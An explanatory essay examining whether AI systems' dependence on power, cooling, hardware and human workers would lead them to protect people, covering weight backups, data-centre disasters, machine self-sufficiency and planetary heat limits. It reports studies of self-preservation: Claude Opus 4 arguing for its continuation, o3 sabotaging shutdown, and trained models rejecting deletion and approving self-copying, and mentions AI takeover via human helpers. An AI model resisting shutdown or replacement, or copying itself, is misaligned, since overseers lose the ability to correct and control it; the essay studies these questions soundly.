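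Hydrogen sulphide tarnishes copper and silver at concentrations far below those that poison people. Carbon monoxide kills people but does very little to a circuit board. A data centre's operator can protect against either gas by filtering the incoming air or sealing the building, but a family hundreds of kilometres downwind can't do much about the air outside.

Han and colleagues also ran a simulation showing how a system could cause such harm unintentionally. In it, a scheduling program moved computing work between a technology company's 13 American data centre locations. When the program minimised only the electricity bill, the annual bill fell from about $757 million to $715 million, but the estimated health cost rose from $393 million to $416 million. When it also counted the health cost, the bill was $734 million and the health cost fell to $292 million. Compared with the cheapest schedule,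 the company would have paid $19 million more for electricity and avoided $124 million of harm to other people.

Han and colleagues offer these estimates as an illustration, because they counted only deaths and assumed that each site could use up to 1.5 times its normal energy. Even so, a delegate running that company's computing would have no reason of its own to choose the healthier schedule.

### Which limit comes first

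The table gives rough limits for people and hardware, assuming that nobody has taken special precautions beyond those it mentions.

| Harm | Limit for people | Limit for hardware | Hit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of oxygen | Unconscious within about a minute in pure nitrogen | No direct limit; servers ran for two years in nitrogen | People |
| Heat and humidity | 35 °C wet-bulb for six hours; roughly 22 to 34 °C in a later survival model | 32 to 35 °C for air entering common servers; 45 °C for coolant in some new ones | People outdoors, if the servers have good cooling |
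| Lack of food | Some weeks | None | People |
| Lack of water | About three days | None for sites that need no fresh water; others lose cooling | People, except where servers depend on fresh water |
| Toxic air | No known safe level of fine particles; seconds to years for other pollutants | Gradual corrosion by some gases | Usually people |
| Pathogens | Depends on the disease | None | People |
| Ionising radiation | About 4 grays kills half of untreated people | Often tens of grays or more | People |
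| Flood and fire | Minutes in deep water or thick smoke | Minutes once water or fire reaches live equipment | Either; machines if people have time to leave |
| Geomagnetic storm | No direct injury on the ground | Grid equipment can fail within minutes | Machines |
| Long power loss | Hours for some patients, days for most people | Seconds without backup; as long as fuel lasts with generators | Machines |

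A need shared by people and machines protects people only if the machine's limit comes before the human one. Suppose a condition slowly gets worse. People begin to suffer serious harm at level H, and the delegate's hardware begins to fail at level M. A delegate that looks after only its hardware will act shortly before M. If M comes before H, it acts while people are still safe. If H comes first, people are harmed until the delegate acts, because it has no reason of its own to act sooner.

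A cautious delegate would leave itself a safety margin below M. This would help people a little, but the delegate would base the margin on its uncertainty about its own hardware, so the resulting limit could still be far too high for a human body.

Even when M comes first, people may get no protection, because the delegate can often move its own limit by shielding its hardware, and it will do so if this costs less than improving conditions for everyone. For example, an uncooled server with a limit of 35 °C would be at risk on many summer days that people can survive, but the delegate could buy a chiller instead of keeping the climate mild. With the newer servers and a cooling tower, M would rise to a wet-bulb temperature of about 40 °C, well above the 35 °C at which people die and the 30 or 31 °C at which moderate outdoor work becomes unsafe. Lovelock's limit for machines, a planet with an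 average temperature of about 50 °C, is even further beyond what people could live with.

Whether a loss of oxygen would harm an AI system depends on its source of electricity. A server doesn't need oxygen to run, but a gas turbine does, and natural gas won't burn in air that nitrogen has diluted to below roughly 12 percent oxygen. Breathing air with that percentage at sea level gives people about as much oxygen as they get at an altitude of 4,500 metres, where newcomers often fall ill, though some towns are higher. A delegate that depended on gas turbines would therefore lose its electricity while many people could still survive, which would give it a reason to protect the oxygen supply. Replacing the turbines with solar panels would remove that reason.

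Power loss is the most favourable of the three cases, since an unprotected data centre stops long before most people are in danger. A delegate that uses the public grid has a reason to keep it working, which also benefits homes and hospitals. But its need for power also leads it to install generators, and eventually perhaps to build its own power station. A blackout in the town then no longer affects it, and residents may also have to breathe its exhaust.

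Some harms would leave a well-equipped delegate with no direct cost at all, meaning no damage to its hardware and no interruption to its power or cooling. Many could still cost it something indirectly, for example by killing workers it needed or provoking people to switch it off. They include:

- a fall in oxygen, if its electricity doesn't come from burning fuel
- humid heat that is too much for people outdoors but not for its cooling system
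- failed harvests and the loss of farmland
- poisons and germs in drinking water, and shortages of fresh water if it can cool its servers without any
- fine particles, carbon monoxide and other pollution that its filters remove or its equipment tolerates
- epidemics, including those that spread only among people far from its sites
- radiation at doses that harm people but not its chips
- slow damage such as cancer, infertility or impaired development in children, which may take longer to appear than a server lasts
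- blackouts in homes and hospitals, if it has its own power supply

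## What copies preserve and whether machines could run without people

Even a fire that destroys a data centre may do an AI delegate very little harm if someone has stored the same model elsewhere. A model's weights are easy to store. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running the model takes far more equipment. Meta trained it on H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so an operator would need power, cooling and at least eleven of these chips just to load the uncompressed weights.

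Weights stay the same until somebody retrains the model, so a year-old copy is as good as a new one. The delegate in the solar valley would also have records of leases, repairs and water levels. These change every day, so a year-old copy of them would be nearly useless.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose an operator keeps a copy at each of five sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance of losing its copy each year. If the losses are independent, meaning that a loss at one site does not change the chance of a loss at another, the chance of losing all five in one year is 0.01 to the fifth power, or 1 in 10 billion. The real risk would be lower, because the operator could usually replace one lost copy before losing the next. In many rich countries, a person in their early sixties also has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying within a year, but people cannot reduce that risk by keeping copies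 of themselves.

The sites may share a weakness, however. A common-cause failure is one event or fault that destroys or disables many copies at once. Suppose each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of a failure that destroys every copy, and each site otherwise has an independent 1 percent chance of being lost. With n sites, the yearly chance of losing everything is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ⁿ.

| Sites | Independent losses only | With a 0.1% common-cause failure |
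|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% |

The second site removes about nine-tenths of the risk, but adding more sites cannot bring it below 0.1 percent a year, or about 9.5 percent over a century. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they suggest that an operator who already has two or three copies would gain more by making them less alike than by adding more. For example, the operator could keep one copy offline in another country, under another company's control.

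Some shared causes of failure would erase the weights, while others would only stop the running copies. Malicious code could delete every copy reachable over a network, but not one on a disconnected disk. A software fault could stop all the running copies at once, because they are the same program. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If a geomagnetic storm or a cyberattack brought down a large electricity grid, the weights would be safe, but data centres on that grid would stop once their backup fuel ran out. War can destroy both disks and power stations. If the supply of new chips ended, the running copies would gradually disappear as their hardware wore out.

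Identical copies also have identical flaws. An input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. People differ in their genes and immune systems, which is one reason even very deadly epidemics leave survivors.

A delegate that wanted to avoid these failures would have a reason to prevent wars, and people would benefit from that too.

### A fire in South Korea and drone strikes in the Gulf

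On 26 September 2025 a lithium battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service, a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The government lost the use of hundreds of computer systems, although it had copies of most of the data. According to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025), contractors were moving ageing batteries away from the servers as a precaution, and more than 200 firefighters took almost a day to put out the fire. Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025) reports that 96 key systems went down and that staff shut down hundreds more to prevent further damage, for a total of 647.

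According to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, 95 of the 96 burnt systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, whose 858 terabytes of government files, about a thousand times the size of the Llama weights, are permanently lost.

The other data survived, but the government had too few machines ready to use it. The Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment* notes that a twin system in another region could have kept services going. The Asia Business Daily also reports that none of the 96 systems had a standby server, and that only 4.3 percent of all the systems at Daejeon did. The national system for reporting infectious diseases stayed down until 28 October, so health officials took urgent reports by telephone and collected others through online forms. A delegate with good backups and no spare hardware could be down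 for just as long, and people would have to do its work.

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another struck near an AWS site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS initially estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

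AWS never fully recovered the sites. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the damage spread in April and took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates.

An AWS "availability zone" is a group of one or more data centres. Customers can keep copies in several zones so that a failure in one doesn't matter. The damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone and, in AWS's words, "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). An attacker can target two zones, while an accidental fire is unlikely to reach both. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility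 for an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*.

Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that most AWS customers in the Emirates restarted in other parts of the world, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Copies on another continent were therefore out of range of this war, though a larger one might reach them.

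Governments and companies can also protect the hardware better. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that Emirati officials have raised the idea of building data centres underground, according to people familiar with the discussions. AI data centres are larger and therefore easier targets than the ones Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, so a bunker might well be worth the money. But it would also weaken a delegate's reason to prevent a war, since the people in the city above would be no safer.

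### Whether a surviving copy matters to the system

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its public models and of models it uses heavily inside the company. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. The promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as Anthropic does, so a bankruptcy could lead to the loss of every copy, much as a fire would if they were all stored at one site.

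Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights included research, some users' attachment to particular models, the possibility that models have welfare, and safety. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it behaved in misaligned ways when the test left it no other option. Preserving the weights might make such a system less likely to resist replacement, but only if the system treats the storage of its weights as survival.

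The blog post *Model weight preservation* doubts that a model survives just because its weights are preserved. It welcomes Anthropic's preservation promise as a precedent but compares weights to DNA. A man who learned that scientists would use his DNA to create happy people after his death would have no reason to expect to wake up as one of them. The post admits that the comparison is inexact, because weights encode a model's psychology and DNA does not encode a person's, but replies that an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy wouldn't save anyone from death either. On one alternative view, a particular piece of hardware running the model would have to survive. A company could then preserve the model only by never reusing that hardware for a newer one, which would be far too expensive.

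Training can change how a model answers this question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* trained versions of five open-weight models to use "I" for different things: the weights, the process running at that moment, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The training texts contained no wishes or value judgements. Each version then had to approve or reject a plan to end one of these things. Rejections of plans to end what a version identified with rose by an average of 45 percentage points for the weights and 52 for the running process, but only 8 for the goal.

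In another test, the researchers proposed shutting a model down, deleting its parameters and giving its work to an identical system. The original models approved 47 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for versions that identified with their weights and 95 percent for versions that identified with their goal. When the replacement was an unrelated model, approval among the versions that identified with their weights fell to 18 percent. Those versions also approved making an unneeded copy of themselves 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the original models. All of these results come from answers to short written scenarios, and a model controlling real equipment might behave differently.

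*How to Count AIs* describes tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the researchers replaced "yourself" with "the machine" in the instruction to allow a shutdown. The paper concludes from these and related tests that at least some models have self-interested concern for their copies. But changing the wording can affect a model's behaviour in many ways, so this result is weak evidence about what o3 valued.

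A delegate might not value its own continuation. If its only goal was to supply the valley with power, it would not need a backup once another system could do the job as well, so people could not rely on danger to its hardware to make it careful. A delegate that valued only the process now running would be more like a person, since no backup could preserve that process. It would have a strong reason to prevent fires and wars near its servers, but no self-interested reason to prevent a famine.

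A model's weights normally stay fixed during use, and a computer can copy them exactly in minutes or hours. But a person's memories and habits depend on connections between brain cells, which change throughout life. Nobody knows how to read all these connections and write them into another brain, so a person who dies can leave notes for a successor but not a copy of themselves.

### What machines would have to do for themselves

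A disk in a vault would be no use to a delegate if nobody was left to build and power the machines that run it. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what it would take to remove this dependence. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died.

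This definition depends on both what AI systems can do and what people have allowed them to run. A system might be able to operate a power station while people still did the work. If everyone then died, it might not be able to build enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra expects companies to close this gap within a couple of years, because automating their own production would make it faster and cheaper.

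The population would have to take over at least the following work:

- running and repairing power stations and the grid, and building new ones
- mining high-purity quartz, metals and other raw materials
- making silicon wafers from the quartz and etching circuits into them with lithography machines, which print patterns using light
- making the lithography machines, memory, cables and cooling equipment
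- constructing data centres and replacing failed servers
- building and repairing the robots that do all of this
- transporting everything between the sites

Growth would add problems, such as finding substitutes for scarce materials. Cotra mentions that the systems might also have to adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry. They could do this by changing their hardware, but that would not protect people still living in the affected areas.

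Some of this work could not wait long, because AI hardware often fails. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, and attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The cluster had 16,384 chips, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight in each server, would have about 29 interruptions a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of this size would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average.

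Most interruptions don't leave a chip permanently broken. A large training job can stop when a single part fails, but software can often restart it on other machines. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Software can't fix a broken server, though, so a cluster that nobody repairs shrinks. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system, and estimates that bigger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover failures.

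*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent, a loss of 2 percent a month would halve the working hardware in just under three years, and 5 percent would halve it in a little over one. These estimates are pessimistic, since a robot might fix many of the machines with a new cable or fan. A population with no new chips could also run its old ones more slowly and at lower temperatures, and collect others from homes and offices. Its solar panels might last 25 years or more. It could perhaps survive a long time this way, but it could not keep growing without making chips.

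The population might not need to copy all of today's chip industry. Companies built the present supply chain to produce enormous numbers of chips at low cost, and machines with no customers could accept a slower method. For example, they could draw circuits with a beam of electrons, which takes much longer but avoids the most complicated lithography machines. They would still need very pure materials and robots good enough to keep the factory running.

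### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years of her January 2026 post, and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. In their debate in the magazine Asterisk, he gave a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

They disagree first about robots. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots have much worse hands than people, whose fingers have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He is even more concerned about repairs. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. About six years before the debate, Lee wrote about small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and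 the company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Once there is a good humanoid prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more affordable robots.

Cotra suspects that software holds robots back more than their bodies do. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so better AI would have bodies to control. She asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate from production that doubled every year once everyone accepted that the bodies were good enough. Lee answered that manufacturing growth would be fairly predictable, but the ease of repair would not.

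The doubling example shows how far apart the estimates are. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That would be enough for the millions of robots doing physical work that Cotra describes, provided the early ones still worked. The total would not reach 100 million until the fourteenth year. If the robots wore out within months, even 10 million built over ten years would be far too few.

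Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and have never written them down. AI Impacts made much the same point about engineers' local knowledge.

Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this unwritten skill because she thinks demand for AI chips will exceed what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. She adds that a generally capable system could learn as people do, by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable and that companies will push in this direction. But he suspects that most routine jobs in chip factories are already automated, and that the remaining work depends on the knowledge that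 is hardest to move to a new place.

The need to automate many tasks seems to favour Lee if each is automated independently. If 20 kinds of work were essential, and each had an independent 95 percent chance of becoming fully automatic by 2036, the chance that all 20 did would be about 36 percent (0.95^20). The chances would not be independent if general-purpose robots arrived, since the same advance could automate mining, construction and repairs together. Cotra expects roughly this, by analogy with language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. Lee expects specialised machines to do most of each job, with a person nearby to load the parts or fix the robot.

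Cotra also thinks very capable AI systems might manage without humanoids by directing laboratory work and inventing tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Both would watch the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots over the next few years. Lee's doubts about repair seem well founded, given how slowly reliable robots have spread. His case is weaker if AI systems become much better at designing robots, because past delays occurred when human engineers did the design.

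### How the dependence could fade

Companies could automate the supply chain in stages. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80,000 Hours, 2026) lists three feedback loops to watch: AI systems improving AI software, then designing and manufacturing chips, and finally running the whole physical supply chain down to the raw materials. In the interview, Cotra expected that AI systems would beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, and thought they might take over the physical work within another year or two. On Lee's view, the last stage would take far longer.

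Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the physical work, people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody is sure whether the machines could keep running without them. People could test this only by stopping work for long enough, which would be expensive and would also show the AI systems their own weaknesses.

Well before then, a delegate could become able to run longer without people. Stored fuel might keep it running for a week without deliveries, and robots that swap failed servers might extend this to several months. A warehouse of spare chips could add a few years. If an epidemic kept most technicians at home for a year, a delegate that could last only a month without them would have a strong reason to stop the epidemic early, while one that could last two years could wait and rehire the survivors, even though it still couldn't make a chip by itself.

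The number of people the delegate needs might fall much more slowly. If robots go from doing 90 percent of the work to doing 99 percent, each unit of output needs a tenth as much human labour. But if output grows tenfold, the delegate needs as many people as before. Rapid growth could therefore prolong its need for workers while increasing its demand for land and power.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, count how many people could be lost without affecting the systems, and track that number over time. She thinks the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand matters a great deal for AI takeover, because a hostile system might find a thousand people willing to help, or force them to.

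## What staying within human limits would cost a growing machine economy

Machines that no longer needed workers would still share a planet with people. Their energy use would heat it and their solar panels would cover land, and both would harm people long before they harmed the machines. A machine economy that stayed within human limits would therefore have to give up some growth. How much would depend mainly on where it got its energy and whether it could expand beyond Earth.

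### Why energy use heats the planet

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) says that computation, at its physical limit, "is heat dissipation". This heat can leave the Earth only as infrared radiation. A warmer surface radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until as much energy leaves as arrives.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies how AI could change economic growth, expects a machine economy to run into this limit. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that a shortage of workers now holds industry back, because a new factory is worth little without people to run it. With robots doing that work, industry could keep doubling until it ran short of something else, such as metals, room for solar panels or the Earth's capacity to shed heat.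 He says that if people built too many nuclear power plants, "eventually the oceans would boil".

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, describe the limit with an equation for the planet's energy balance:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Dividing by four spreads the light over the whole globe, which has four times the area of the disc that catches it. That leaves about 238 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight, and waste heat adds Q. The right-hand side is the radiation that escapes from a surface at temperature T, where σ is a physical constant and τ allows for the heat greenhouse gases trap. For small amounts of waste heat, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3 °C.

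### From 20 terawatts to 1,900

The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gas emissions add, which is nearly 70 times as much. An economy that ran on fossil fuels would therefore overheat the planet with carbon dioxide long before its waste heat mattered.

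Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by roughly 3 °C. To release that much heat directly, machines would have to use about 1,900 terawatts (3.7 watts for each of the Earth's 510 trillion square metres). This is about 94 times today's energy use. If use doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 6.6 years. At 2 percent growth, roughly the average since the start of the industrial era, it would take about 230 years.

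Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Their power use would have to double about 15 times to reach 1,900 terawatts.

Warming of 3 °C on top of what greenhouse gases have already caused would probably leave most of the Earth habitable, although it could bring lethal humid heat to parts of the Persian Gulf and South Asia. It is therefore not a sharp threshold for habitability. The exact choice of limit makes little difference to the timing, because the economy would reach a limit of half or twice as many watts only one doubling sooner or later.

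The equation gives only about 1.1 °C of warming for 3.7 watts per square metre because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Balbi and Lingam say real warming would probably be greater than they calculate. When they tested the equation against climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

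The table shows the energy use that would produce each amount of warming. One column uses the equation, and the other assumes that every 3.7 watts per square metre causes 3 °C of warming. That assumption becomes unreliable after several degrees because feedbacks can strengthen as the planet heats. The thresholds at 6, 12 and 42 °C come from Balbi and Lingam, and the one at 35 °C is Lovelock's limit for machines.

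| Warming | Likely effect | Energy use, no feedbacks | Energy use, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | Same as doubled carbon dioxide | 5,100 TW | 1,900 TW |
| 6 °C | Possible collapse of global biodiversity, if the warming is fast | 10,400 TW | 3,800 TW |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 21,500 TW | 7,500 TW |
| 35 °C | Average of 50 °C, Lovelock's limit for machines | 71,000 TW | 22,000 TW |
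| 42 °C | Planet may start to lose its oceans to space | 88,000 TW | 26,000 TW |

The physicist Tom Murphy projected historical growth in energy use far into the future and found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, according to UC San Diego. Murphy calls this scenario unrealistic and says it shows that such growth has to end, and isn't a prediction.

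More efficient machines would delay the limit but not remove it. If they did the same work with a tenth of the energy, the economy could double 3.3 more times before it produced as much heat as before. That would take more than a century at 2 percent growth, but only about three years if energy use doubled annually.

### How fast energy use could double

Doubling every year would be about 35 times faster than the historical rate. *The AI industrial explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that such growth may be physically possible. With present production methods, robots instead of workers, and all output reinvested, the economy could double about every seven months at the fastest. If solar panels replace fossil fuels, the doubling time rises to about 17 months, because today's panels take so much energy to make. At this slower rate, energy use would reach 1,900 terawatts in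 about nine and a half years.

The post then describes a much lighter solar power system, a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and replace after a year. In theory, this system could double every ten days to a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell that companies don't yet make on a large scale, and the post acknowledges that robots and chips may take longer to reproduce than panels.

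Mineral shortages might also slow the growth. The film and its cables would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though the post suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium. The post's figures give 884 million tonnes of copper for 1,000 terawatts, against known resources of 1,500 million tonnes, so copper would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, slightly below the 3 °C heat limit. This conflicts with the post's claim that copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land. Machines could substitute aluminium for some of the copper, but they might well run short of materials before they endangered the climate.

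The oceans would also delay the warming by absorbing a great deal of heat. The full 3 °C might take decades or longer to arrive after energy use reached 1,900 terawatts, so a fast-growing economy could pass the human limit while the weather still seemed tolerable. A delegate that monitored only the temperature would notice too late, so it would have to limit energy use directly.

### Sources that add heat and sources that redirect sunlight

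The 1,900-terawatt limit applies to energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Coal, oil, gas, and nuclear fission and fusion all release such energy as heat, and geothermal plants bring heat up from underground much faster than it would have escaped. Wind and hydroelectric power add almost no heat, because they draw on energy that the Sun has already supplied and that would soon have turned into heat anyway.

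Solar panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb light that would otherwise have bounced back into space. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* calls both solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for computing, which overstates the case for solar. Balbi and Lingam estimate that, with perfectly efficient panels, the extra heat would be at most about 30 percent of the power the panels supplied. They call this a lower bound for real panels, which convert much less of the light.

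A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and the panels in *The AI industrial explosion* would turn 40 of those watts into electricity. If desert sand reflects 35 percent of the light and the panels reflect 10 percent, the panels absorb 50 watts per square metre more than the sand would, which adds 1.25 watts of heat to the planet for each watt of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts. On these rough assumptions, the 3 °C limit allows about 630 terawatts of nuclear electricity or 1,500 terawatts of desert solar.

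Panels on cropland, which reflects perhaps 20 percent of sunlight, would add only about half a watt of heat per watt of electricity. Panels over the dark ocean might cool the planet slightly. Machines could also offset the heat from desert panels by making other surfaces whiter. Balbi and Lingam caution that large solar farms can warm or cool their surroundings in complicated ways, so these figures give only a rough idea of the differences.

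### What machines would give up

If only hardware limited a machine economy, it might keep growing until the average temperature approached Lovelock's 50 °C. By either column of the table, it could then use 12 to 14 times as much energy as the 3 °C human limit allows. Staying within the human limit would therefore mean giving up more than nine-tenths of the energy it could use on Earth. If cautious machines stopped at an average of 30 °C, where Lovelock feared runaway warming, they could still use about five times as much energy as the human limit allows.

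The loss looks smaller when measured in time. A twelvefold increase is about three and a half doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would go from the human limit to the machine limit in under four years. At 2 percent growth, the same increase would take around 125 years.

The 3 °C limit of 1,900 terawatts would still allow about 240 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people, compared with 2.5 kilowatts today. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could use that power to do the thinking of nearly 12,000 people for every person alive. Shulman's own budget for the Earth is larger, at about a million watts per person, because he imagines machines harvesting 5 to 10 percent of incoming sunlight. Even 5 percent is about 10,000 terawatts, and if nuclear plants released that much heat, they would exceed the 3 °C limit more than five times over.

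A chiller can protect a data centre by pumping heat outdoors, but it can't move heat off the planet. Machines could offset this heat by blocking some sunlight, and Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and shades in space. A shade would have to block about 1.6 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs to cancel 3.7 watts per square metre, and about 18 percent to cancel the heat from 22,000 terawatts. Blocking 18 percent would also leave crops and solar panels with less light. If the shade failed while the machines kept running, the planet would start to warm, eventually by tens of degrees. A delegate pursuing further growth might still choose a shade over stopping, and people would then depend indefinitely on the shade being maintained.

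### A hectare of panels against a hectare of crops

At 40 watts per square metre, a hectare of tightly packed solar panels would deliver 400 kilowatts. The Californian arrays that Stid and colleagues studied produce perhaps a quarter of that, partly because of the gaps between rows. The farmland under those arrays had fed about 22 people per hectare. A person's food supplies roughly 100 watts, or 2.2 kilowatts for all 22, so the tightly packed panels would yield about 180 times as much energy as the food.

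Electricity can't replace food, so the comparison matters mainly for who can afford the land. At an illustrative price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, 400 kilowatts would earn about $105,000 a year before costs. Eight tonnes of wheat, a good harvest from one hectare, would earn $1,600 at $200 a tonne. Electricity would get cheaper as panels spread, but its price would have to fall about 65-fold before the wheat earned as much. This difference in earnings is why unprotected farmland could disappear so quickly in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, where people have also lost their wages.

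Sparing farmland would hold back the machine economy as a whole much less. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts. Cropland covers roughly 1.6 billion hectares, or 11 percent of the land, so leaving it to farmers would give up about 640 terawatts. An economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in two months. Sparing pasture as well would raise the loss to about a third of the total and the delay to around seven months.

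Each builder still has a reason to take farmland, which is often flat and already has roads. The heat limit adds another, because panels warm the planet less on dark soil than on bright sand. A delegate that tried to minimise warming without counting food might therefore choose the fields over the desert. Floating panels would avoid both problems, but storms make them expensive, and they would shade the sea life beneath.

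People might also learn to make food without farmland. *Radical Energy Abundance* suggests that by 2050 solar panels and chemistry could supply most food from 0.1 percent of the land. Its author's company, Terraform Industries, makes synthetic gas from sunlight and air, so the estimate comes from an enthusiast. At 40 watts per square metre, that area would deliver about 6 terawatts. Food for 8 billion people provides 0.8 terawatts, so about 13 percent of the electricity would have to end up as food energy. If this worked, a machine economy could take over farmland without starving anyone, but people would then depend on factories and electricity for every meal.

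### The price of the Earth from space

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. At the Earth's distance, sunlight is spread over a sphere of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, and the Earth's disc covers about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres of it. Shulman similarly puts the solar energy and heat-shedding capacity of the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times the Earth's.

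Yudkowsky's superintelligences could easily spare the Earth's sunlight if they wanted to, because they could collect sunlight elsewhere in space. But a machine economy with no industry in space has only the Earth, so it would have to give up far more to spare the planet.

As the space economy grows, machines lose a smaller share of their possible energy by staying within the human limit on Earth. Suppose again that the machine limit on Earth is 22,000 terawatts and the human limit is 1,900. With no industry in space, machines that stop at the human limit lose 91 percent of their possible energy. They lose 48 percent once they use 20,000 terawatts in space, and about 1 percent once they use 2 million. If the space economy doubled every year, it would grow from 20,000 to 2 million terawatts in less than seven years.

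### Why the order of expansion matters

People would be in most danger if machines outgrew the human limit before they could expand in space. Suppose energy use on Earth doubles every year from today's level. If self-sustaining space industry is ready when use reaches 1,000 terawatts, machines can move further growth there and never need to pass the human limit of 1,900 terawatts on Earth. If it isn't ready until 10,000 terawatts, energy use on Earth will pass the limit about two and a half years before machines can expand in space. They would then have to delay further growth or make the planet much hotter.

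Staying within human limits need not delay the move into space much. Launching one kilogram to orbit on a present-day rocket takes very roughly a gigajoule of fuel energy. An economy held to the human limit of 1,900 terawatts could launch about 600 million tonnes a year with 1 percent of its energy, far more than all of today's rockets carry. The greater obstacle would be designing industry that works in space, and overheating the Earth would do little to help with that.

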